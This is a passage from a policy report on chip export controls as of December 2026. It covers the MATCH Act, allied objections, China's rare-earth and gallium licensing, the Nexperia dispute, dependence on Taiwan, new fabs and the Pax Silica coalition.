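In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip made with American technology, which in practice covers almost every modern machine. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls. South Korea got no exemption, though it could earn one by adopting equivalent controls. American officials were using exemptions to reward allies that adopted controls and the rule to threaten those that didn't, but the threat barely applied to the countries with the most important machines.

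### What allies can do under their own laws

CSIS found in its early 2025 survey that all five main allied suppliers can license chipmaking machines on their own authority, but have less power to restrict particular customers or services such as repairs.

| | Can it add machines to its control list? | Can it restrict named companies? | Can it restrict services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, under EU law, as in 2023 | Only through sanctions | For weapons of mass destruction |
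| Germany | Yes, under the same EU law | Only through sanctions | For weapons of mass destruction |
| Japan | Yes, as in 2023 | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | For weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | For weapons of mass destruction, plus a separate law on industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes, with some controls specific to China | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | For weapons of mass destruction, plus separate limits on helping China's chip industry |

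CSIS found no ally that had publicly put Chinese chip or AI companies on such a list. Taiwan has since done so, adding Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

The United States also restricts services mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but in 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as support for such weapons. The allies have not adopted this interpretation. To stop its engineers from servicing machines in China, an allied government would probably have to change or reinterpret its law, or restrict the spare parts and software the engineers need.

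Allied controls also tend not to cover goods that a country's companies make abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Some Japanese companies legally avoided the requirement by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline for adopting American restrictions. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill that month. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House.

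The bill has two kinds of restriction. The first applies to "chokepoint" machines and components that no country of concern, including China, can make in volume at close to the market leader's quality. Sellers would need a licence to send these anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The second applies to nearly all equipment and parts with some link to American technology, but only if they are going to listed Chinese factories.

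The original text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). At a committee meeting on 22 April, Baumgartner offered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill that day.

| | Original text | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days |
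| Possible extension | 90 days, once | 60 days, once |
| Licence applications for sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both versions also cover Chinese toolmakers. The substitute would still restrict Huawei and Hua Hong at any factory that makes advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The ban on immersion lithography machines remained.

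American officials would have to start negotiating with allied suppliers as soon as the bill became law. By the deadline, they would have to tell Congress whether every supplier country had adopted controls with the same practical effect and, if not, which had not. For those countries, the Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls. It could claim authority over foreign machines with any American content, or restrict the American components used in such machines. ASML is vulnerable to the second method because it has a subsidiary in San Diego.

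Officials could lift these controls once an ally had adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its controls. The April substitute also protects American toolmakers by forbidding any reading of the bill that would require the United States to restrict its own companies more tightly than allies restrict theirs.

### Why servicing matters

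Lithography and etching machines need almost constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. They can still service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even models they can no longer sell there. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think these machines would stop working within a year if the companies stopped servicing them.

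ChinaTalk doubts that the effect would be so severe. Most of the engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so the factories could offer them jobs. Parts would be a bigger problem. An immersion scanner regularly needs a new laser source, usually from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. It is unclear whether those companies could keep supplying them. The Chinese company RSLaser might provide a substitute, and there is already a large trade in unauthorised parts.

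The final bill is softer on servicing than the original. It would require companies to get permission from Washington to service restricted machines, but would not ban servicing outright, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Its effect would depend on how many licences BIS granted. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

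### Status in December 2026

Congress is using the annual defence bill to pass the measure because it has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to News Radio 94.3 WSC's *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill* (2026). Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a common text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including MATCH and two other chip bills, according to Eastland.

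MATCH is therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still have to pass the combined defence bill and the president has to sign it. The votes are expected around the middle of the month.

The allies' deadline is also uncertain, because negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. Press reports in late November still gave the deadline as 150 days, and Eastland's sources described the changes to the three bills as minimal. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August.

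### How much the toolmakers earn in China

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. The share was close to a third in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, which reposts news reports. Tokyo Electron has depended more heavily on China, where it made roughly 40 per cent of its sales in the year to March 2025, but this figure is too old to compare closely with ASML's forecast for 2026.

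The bill would put only part of this revenue at risk, since both companies also sell China machines for making simpler chips. ASML could also use some of its capacity to supply other customers, because demand already exceeds its planned output for 2027 and 2028. This excess demand would do less to offset lost servicing income, or lost sales of immersion machines if other customers mainly want EUV.

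Tokyo Electron may face a greater risk in the long run. Its Chinese competitors in etching and deposition are much closer to catching up, so any customers it lost might never return.

### The allies' objections and the sponsors' replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch companies. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the US bill went "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). France supports the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Global Times, *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicising the quarrel, but it took several of the European statements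 from Reuters and Bloomberg.

Under the bill, an ally can only choose between imposing the American policy itself and having Washington impose it. The sponsors can point out that the bill begins with negotiations and lets American controls lapse wherever an ally adopts its own, but that doesn't answer the objection.

The bill's sponsors argue that American companies have already given up sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, says the bill would create "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. The complaint is reasonable, because servicing can provide as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk. But Washington chose to make American companies give up that income before its allies had agreed to do the same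 with theirs.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that a cutoff would push China to develop its own machines faster. Brian Mast thinks China probably won't be able to make its own chips for years without allied tools, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Both could be right, since a cutoff could hold China back for several years but leave ASML with a stronger competitor afterwards.

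Many Europeans also see Russia as a more urgent threat than China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, argues that the United States is asking for help against China while it appears accommodating towards Russia, according to Freedom Bunker. In the two-country example, this would lower the value B places on joint denial. American help with Europe's defence could compensate for this, and the House texts direct officials to assess what incentives allies would need. ChinaTalk finds more emphasis on incentives in the Senate version. But the sponsors' public case is almost entirely about China, so it gives Europeans little reason to change their priorities.

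The allies' strongest complaint is about American chip sales. The Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China while Congress was asking the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking machines. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, said this made no sense. The sponsors' best reply is another measure in the same defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so this may not fully answer the complaint. There is still a case for stricter rules on machines than on chips, because a machine helps to make new chips for years, while a chip provides only its own computing power.

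Germany, home to ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, has also objected, according to Freedom Bunker. Japan's government appears to have been much quieter in public than the Dutch, even though Tokyo Electron and Nikon would face the same restrictions.

Allies that agree to the controls also risk Chinese retaliation. In 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Beijing would not simply "swallow" tighter Dutch restrictions. *ASML Aktie* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma has seen no sign of retaliation over the MATCH bill, because Beijing treats it as an American matter. An allied government might therefore find it safer to let Washington impose the controls and take the blame than to adopt them itself.

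## Where do the allies depend on others, and can they rebuild capacity?

The countries that could deny China advanced chips depend on China for many of the minerals in chips, chipmaking machines and data centres. They also rely on Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, for most of their advanced processors. Governments have paid companies to build factories elsewhere, but few of these factories make advanced chips yet.

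### China's position in minerals

China mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths, a family of 17 metals, and refines almost 90 per cent, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the world's capacity to separate the heavier rare earths (cited in 王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

Many countries have rare-earth ores, but the metals are hard to refine because they occur together and react almost identically. A refinery has to treat them with solvents hundreds of times to separate them. China built its refining industry over decades, and ore from Burma and elsewhere usually goes there for processing.

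Gallium, which goes into lasers, power electronics and radio chips, is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite into aluminium. China made 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*). Other countries refine bauxite too, but companies have little reason to compete with China in such a small market. The world produced only about 900 tonnes of gallium that year, worth roughly half a billion dollars at American import prices. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) lists China as a major source of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports.

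### How China licenses exports

A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for permission and name the final user. For yttrium and six other rare earths, the exporter must also prove that the use is civilian, according to The Jakarta Post's *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026). Mining Technology reported when these controls began that the process is opaque and can take weeks to months. The ministry can therefore slow supplies to one country, or even one company, without announcing a ban.

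| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
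| Ban on dual-use goods for Japan's military | January 2026 | In force |

China's October 2025 controls copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing suspended them after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports.

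Even suspended controls affect prices. Erbium, one of the five metals in the October measures, goes into fibre-optic equipment for data centres. Its European price rose 50 per cent between early June and early August 2026 as buyers stocked up in case the truce ended, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

### Yttrium as a political weapon

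China's exports of yttrium products to the United States fell from 333 tonnes in the eight months before it began requiring export licences in April 2025 to 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to Taipei Times (2026). In November 2025 Washington said that China would issue general licences, which would in effect end the controls. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the controls were still in force a month later, although some exporters had received general licences. China then sent 60 tonnes in March 2026, after the White House intervened for a large American company, but none in May or June and 29 tonnes in July.

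The Jakarta Post's columnist concludes that Beijing is supplying just enough to avoid a full confrontation. The timing of the shipments supports this, but deliberate policy may not explain the whole shortage. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even when they have a licence, because they fear a customer might resell the material to a forbidden user.

Japan has fared worse. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered Beijing in November 2025 with remarks about defending Taiwan. China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. China's foreign ministry says its export controls are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*. But the shortage has also reached companies that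 supply chip factories.

China's rare-earth exports to the Netherlands more than doubled in the year to June 2026. TrendForce mentions speculation that Beijing wants to protect its trade in Dutch chipmaking equipment. But some of the rare earths may have passed through Dutch ports on their way to other countries. If the speculation is right, China can reward one member of an alliance while punishing another, which would make a joint response harder.

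### From refinery to etching machine

Yttrium reaches a chip factory in four steps. A Chinese refinery separates it from other rare earths and sells it as yttrium oxide powder. A company such as Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku turns the powder into a coating material. Parts makers coat components with this material, and toolmakers install the coated components inside the chambers of etching machines.

Yttrium oxide coatings protect chips as well as etching machines. These machines cut patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that usually contains fluorine or chlorine. The plasma also attacks the chamber walls, loosening particles that can fall on a wafer and ruin chips, as *Investigation of the Etching Resistance of Yttrium Oxyfluoride Coating* explains. Toolmakers adopted yttrium oxide because it resists plasma much better than older silicon dioxide coatings, according to *Comparison of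 Erosion Behavior and Particle Contamination in Mass-Production CF4/O2 Plasma Chambers*. The coating still wears away, so installed machines need new coated parts. The newer coatings in these two studies, yttrium fluoride and yttrium oxyfluoride, also contain yttrium.

By November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. A chipmaker can probably afford even the European price, because each machine needs so little, but it may not find a seller.

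### How long would stocks last?

The time depends on how much is in store, how much still arrives and how far users can cut back. If a country's stock equals S months of normal use, it will last:

S ÷ (u − i) months

Japan imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide from all countries in the first nine months of 2026, about 30 per cent of the amount a year earlier. If the earlier imports matched normal use, imports at the current rate would meet about 30 per cent of that use, and a stock equal to six months of normal use would cover the rest for about nine months (6 ÷ 0.7). If companies also cut their use by a fifth, the stock would last a year (6 ÷ 0.5).

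Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret. In November 2025, six industry sources estimated that yttrium stocks outside China would last between one and 12 months (Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, 2025, *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*). If Japan's stocks were in that range and its use did not fall, they would have run out between the end of 2025 and April 2027. The memory maker Kioxia said in November 2026 that its production was unaffected, so the shortest estimates were too pessimistic, at least for large buyers. Japanese officials had warned in October that shortages could disrupt production within months, although the industry minister denied it (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*).

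American companies that use gallium consumed 19,000 kilograms in 2025 and held 3,400 kilograms at the end of the year, enough to last about nine weeks without imports. Consumption rose slightly in 2025 even though China banned exports to the United States for most of the year. American gallium imports more than doubled, at prices about 30 per cent higher. China makes nearly all primary gallium, so much of the imported metal probably came from China through other countries. Jackson and colleagues report that rerouting is harder with yttrium because traders fear losing their own supplies.

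The shortages have hurt small suppliers first. Two North American coating firms had to pause production, while chip factories kept running. American chipmakers have also had trouble getting scandium, a rare earth they need for parts in 5G phones. One US official told Reuters that China seemed to be targeting the chip industry in particular.

### Replacing Chinese minerals

Alternative supplies of yttrium are small or still years away. USA Rare Earth delivered the first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and Solvay expects its first shipments of Brazilian raw material for its French refinery that year. The American company ReElement set a target in 2025 of reaching a capacity of 400 tonnes a year by March 2026. That is more than the roughly 300 tonnes the United States used in 2025.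 Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese minerals to last at least a decade.

China would also hurt itself by using its minerals too aggressively as leverage. According to Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted its access to chipmaking chemicals in 2019. Countries cut off from China's minerals could do the same, as could China if other countries withhold chipmaking machines from it. Liu also reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of China's silicon, which gives the allies some leverage over materials too.

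### The Nexperia dispute

China can also disrupt supply through factories on its territory. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. It used to send many of them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging.

In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company. According to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, the government cited serious governance failures and said that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive at the time, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three non-Chinese board members. The government also wanted to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. Beijing responded by banning exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers soon ran short.

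Both governments reversed their measures within about two months, but Nexperia remains divided. A Dutch court has taken control of the company away from Wingtech, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Nexperia's Chinese units stopped obeying the Dutch head office in October 2025 and have since been testing wafers from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The court's freeze prevents Nexperia from selling or restructuring its main Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.

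In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia is also suing Wingtech for $2 billion. Wingtech has rejected a plan to keep the Chinese business and accept a minority stake in the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

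Other companies can make chips like Nexperia's, so Nexperia did not have a lasting chokepoint like ASML's. But carmakers have to test new parts before using them, so a shortage of even an easily replaceable chip can stop a production line for weeks. The Netherlands had the legal power to take over Nexperia's management, but it could not make the company's Chinese factory ship its products.

### Taiwan and the cost of a war

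Nearly every leading AI processor comes from TSMC, which does most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging in Taiwan. TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona once its planned factories there are complete. Even then, a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, in its first year. Taiwan would lose 40 per cent of its output, China 17 per cent and the United States 7 per cent. A blockade without a war would reduce world output by about 5 per cent. These figures include the effects of lost trade and financial panic as well as chip shortages, and they depend heavily on assumptions about how other countries would respond.

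Estimates for the whole economy are a poor guide to the effect on AI. Existing data centres would keep running, so AI companies would keep the compute they already had but lose growth. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, two years without new ones would leave it at a quarter of the expected size. The loss would be smaller if factories in Arizona and South Korea kept working.

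A blockade could stop Taiwan's factories without damaging them. The island imports almost all its fuel, generates over 40 per cent of its electricity from gas and usually stores less than two weeks' supply of gas. The disruption of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 also threatened Taiwan's gas supply. Qatar, whose gas tankers have to pass through the strait, has recently supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. It also produces around a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers.

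### Does dependence on Taiwan prevent an attack?

Some analysts believe that Taiwan's factories protect it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". China buys many chips from Taiwan and would lose them in a war. It could not simply capture TSMC and keep making chips, because the factories need foreign parts, software and engineers. The United States also has a strong economic reason to defend the island.

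Sceptics reply that China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC and that its leaders may accept huge economic losses for a political goal. The Bloomberg estimate suggests that China would lose a much larger share of its output than the United States would, so economic self-interest should discourage an attack even without the chips.

Export controls may weaken the protection Taiwan gets from making advanced chips. Chinese companies can no longer buy most advanced AI processors from TSMC, so they have less to lose if it stops making them. A war would also deprive American AI developers of far more new compute than their Chinese rivals. If Beijing came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, that imbalance could make an attack more tempting. Taiwan also worries that Washington might care less about defending it once American factories can make the chips the United States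 needs, so its government wants TSMC to keep its newest technology in Taiwan. Moving production abroad would make a war less damaging for the allies but might also make it slightly more likely, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much.

### New factories

The table shows how far the main projects had progressed by early 2026. The dates for future production come from the companies, and the support figures are upper limits or commitments, so some of the money may never be paid.

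| Project | Already producing | Planned | Cost and public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm chips at one fab since late 2024 | 3 nm in 2027, then 2 nm; at least six fabs in all | $165 billion; up to $6.6 billion in grants |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | None | 2 nm from 2026, two years later than first promised | About $37 billion; up to $4.7 billion |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | None at the new fabs | Idaho in 2027, New York around 2030 | About $200 billion, including research; up to $6.4 billion |
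| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm prototypes | Volume production in fiscal 2027 | About ¥5 trillion; ¥1.7 trillion committed by 2025 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | 12 to 28 nm chips at one fab since late 2024 | A second fab | Over $20 billion; up to ¥1.2 trillion |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | None | 12 to 28 nm from 2027 | Over €10 billion; €5 billion |

Of these six, only TSMC's Arizona site was mass-producing chips advanced enough for AI data centres. (Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, mostly for itself.) TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to produce over 600,000 wafers a year, about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 17 million it could make worldwide in 2024. The worldwide figure includes older kinds of chip, so Arizona's share of TSMC's advanced production will be larger.

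Nvidia began making Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby and plans to open it in 2028. Until then, the Arizona fab offers only limited protection against a blockade. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in 2025 that the fab's chips cost between 5 and 20 per cent more. That difference is small compared with the profit margins on AI chips.

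Rapidus is the riskiest project because it was founded in 2022, had never mass-produced a chip, and is trying to start with one of the most advanced processes in the world. Its working prototype is an achievement, but the company still has to raise its yields and win customers from TSMC. The Kumamoto and Dresden fabs carry less technical risk, but they mainly serve carmakers and other manufacturers, so they would help more in a dispute like Nexperia's than in a shortage of AI chips.

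The EU passed its Chips Act in 2023 to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030. Member states competed for factories, and total investment came to barely €80 billion, according to Elcano. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for a plant that Intel later cancelled. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that Europe was on course for only 11.7 per cent by 2030. The same year, all 27 member states called for a successor, often called Chips Act 2.0, with quicker approvals and more attention to technologies that other countries can't do without. Developing such technologies may be a better goal than a share of world production, since ASML gives Europe far more influence than another factory for car chips would.

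### Electricity, workers and memory

New chips can't be used until a data centre can power them. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 including its share of the server and cooling. A million of them would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

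American developers often wait years for a grid connection or a large transformer. Many want to build their own gas power stations instead, but the turbine blades need heat-resistant coatings that contain yttrium. The same Chinese licences can affect both chip factories and the electricity that runs the chips. Turbine makers reported no direct harm in November 2025, although Siemens Energy said finding other sources of rare earths would take time.

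Skilled workers are also scarce. TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough people to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. But its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was built in less than two years. The US chip industry's trade association warned in 2023 that 67,000 of the industry's jobs could be unfilled by 2030. Immigration policy can make the problem worse. In September 2025, US officials alarmed other Asian investors by detaining more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia.

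A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could hold back the allies even if the new processor factories succeed. Micron's New York site won't add to supply before about 2030. Its Idaho factory should start sooner, but it will need time to reach full production and pass customers' tests.

China, by contrast, can build data centres and connect them quickly, but has too few good chips to put in them. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and added over 350 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that year. It also accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing and makes much of its own electrical equipment.

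Plentiful electricity can make up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 processors, has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but uses roughly four times as much electricity. An operator with cheap power may accept that trade. But the Huawei system also needs more than five times as many processors, and SMIC can make only a limited number.

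## What has the Pax Silica coalition agreed and built?

Pax Silica is the main attempt by the United States and its partners to deal with these weaknesses together. The US State Department launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories, data centres and ports. Its members have agreed on aims and a few definitions but have accepted no binding duties. They have announced large investments, though they have published little evidence of actual spending.

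### The founding declaration

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text is little more than a page long in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technologies and respond to dumping (selling goods at artificially low prices to drive out competitors). They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology, including chips and frontier models.

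At least two versions of the Pax Silica declaration are in circulation. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* mentions "countries or entities of concern" and commits the signatories to build "only" trusted information networks. The Australian text and the copy on a Lithuanian government website, *Pax Silica Declaration*, contain neither phrase. Countries that trade heavily with China probably find the milder wording easier to sign.

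### Who has joined

Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed the same month. India became the tenth signatory on 20 February, as News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) reported. Sweden also joined. The biggest expansion came in June, when ten more, including the European Union, Germany and Greece, signed in a single week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* counted 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI policy.

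India had a particular reason to join. The AI Diffusion Rule had put it in the middle tier of countries, whereas Pax Silica offers access to American technology with no licensing conditions so far. But in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, because its computing power already comes from Nvidia and Google chips.

The EU was a less obvious member. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told the Hudson Institute in January that Washington and Brussels "deeply diverge" on AI and software but agree more on economic security. The EU signed the declaration five months later, shortly after the European Commission adopted a package of measures to strengthen Europe's own technology industry, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

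The Netherlands, home of ASML and one of the most important places in the chip supply chain, attended the first summit but initially chose not to sign, despite repeated American requests, according to the Atlantic Council. By June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member.

Taiwan attended the launch as a guest and remains a partner, but it has not signed. Most signatories do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes a joint signature awkward. Taiwan can still take part in projects because the State Department lists it among the "countries and economies" eligible for Pax Silica funding.

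Helberg said in January that the coalition had roughly 76 per cent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. This figure probably includes Taiwan, because China and Taiwan together have well over a quarter of world capacity.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. No EU country signed. The other members may not have been invited, since the meeting was called a "Founders Retreat" and these ten governments were also the first ten to sign the original declaration.

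The new declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that members want to protect. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), technologies are sensitive if acquiring them would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The definition covers knowledge and materials as well as finished goods. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Helberg had called for such definitions in January, citing a partner whose largest port turned out to belong to a foreign military.

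These definitions are broad, and the declaration doesn't list specific products or companies. Two members could accept it and still disagree about whether an older lithography machine counts as sensitive. CoCom's detailed lists left less room for such disputes during the Cold War.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage AI innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
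- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

Officials discussed what these groups might deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) by WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

Neither declaration names China. When asked about the second, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" and called AI a shared asset of humanity (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

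### What members do not have to do

Neither declaration requires a member to restrict any export, buy from any other member or share scarce chips in a crisis. Neither has a deadline, a penalty or a procedure for settling disputes. Members agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export controls. Japan could license the sale of an etching machine to a Chinese factory without clearly breaching either document.

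The declarations do not restrain the United States either. On the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for AI chips going to Singapore.

Members might still give up some business with China if they gain enough from the coalition. Helberg said officials were discussing preferential access to one another's markets, beginning with minerals, and limits on dependence that members would tighten over time. Such measures could provide that gain, much like the payment in the earlier two-country example.

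### Money announced and money spent

In March 2026 Helberg announced an investment consortium for energy, minerals and chip supply chains. The State Department then said it "intends, working with Congress" to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. For comparison, TSMC's Arizona factories could receive up to $6.6 billion in US grants.

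The much larger figures in press reports are targets. Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund* reports that Washington would seek as much as $1 trillion in commitments, while Tom's Hardware gives a target of $4 trillion. SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, all founding investors, together manage over $1 trillion, but most of that is already invested elsewhere. Sky News Arabia reported that officials had not explained how they arrived at the trillion-dollar figure or how they would turn it into investment.

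| Plan | Announced amount | Evidence of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | No confirmed figure for money approved by Congress or spent |
| Cargo verification in Panama and later elsewhere | Up to $50 million | No confirmed recipient by 17 November 2026 |
| Investment consortium | Target of $1 trillion or $4 trillion | Mubadala's contribution undisclosed when the plan was announced |

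The first two rows rely mainly on a search of public records in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which notes that the search could have missed awards. The amounts may overlap. The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) describes the Panama project as part of the Pax Silica Fund's work and lists its funding source as existing money for international chip programmes.

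Gulf sovereign funds are investing in AI, though not necessarily through the coalition. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has raised nearly $50 billion and is putting it into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres, according to Dina (2026), *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Counting such deals as Pax Silica projects would exaggerate what the coalition has achieved, because they might have gone ahead without it. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that the consortium needs a few early successes clearly tied to the coalition's aims.

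### How the Panama project would work

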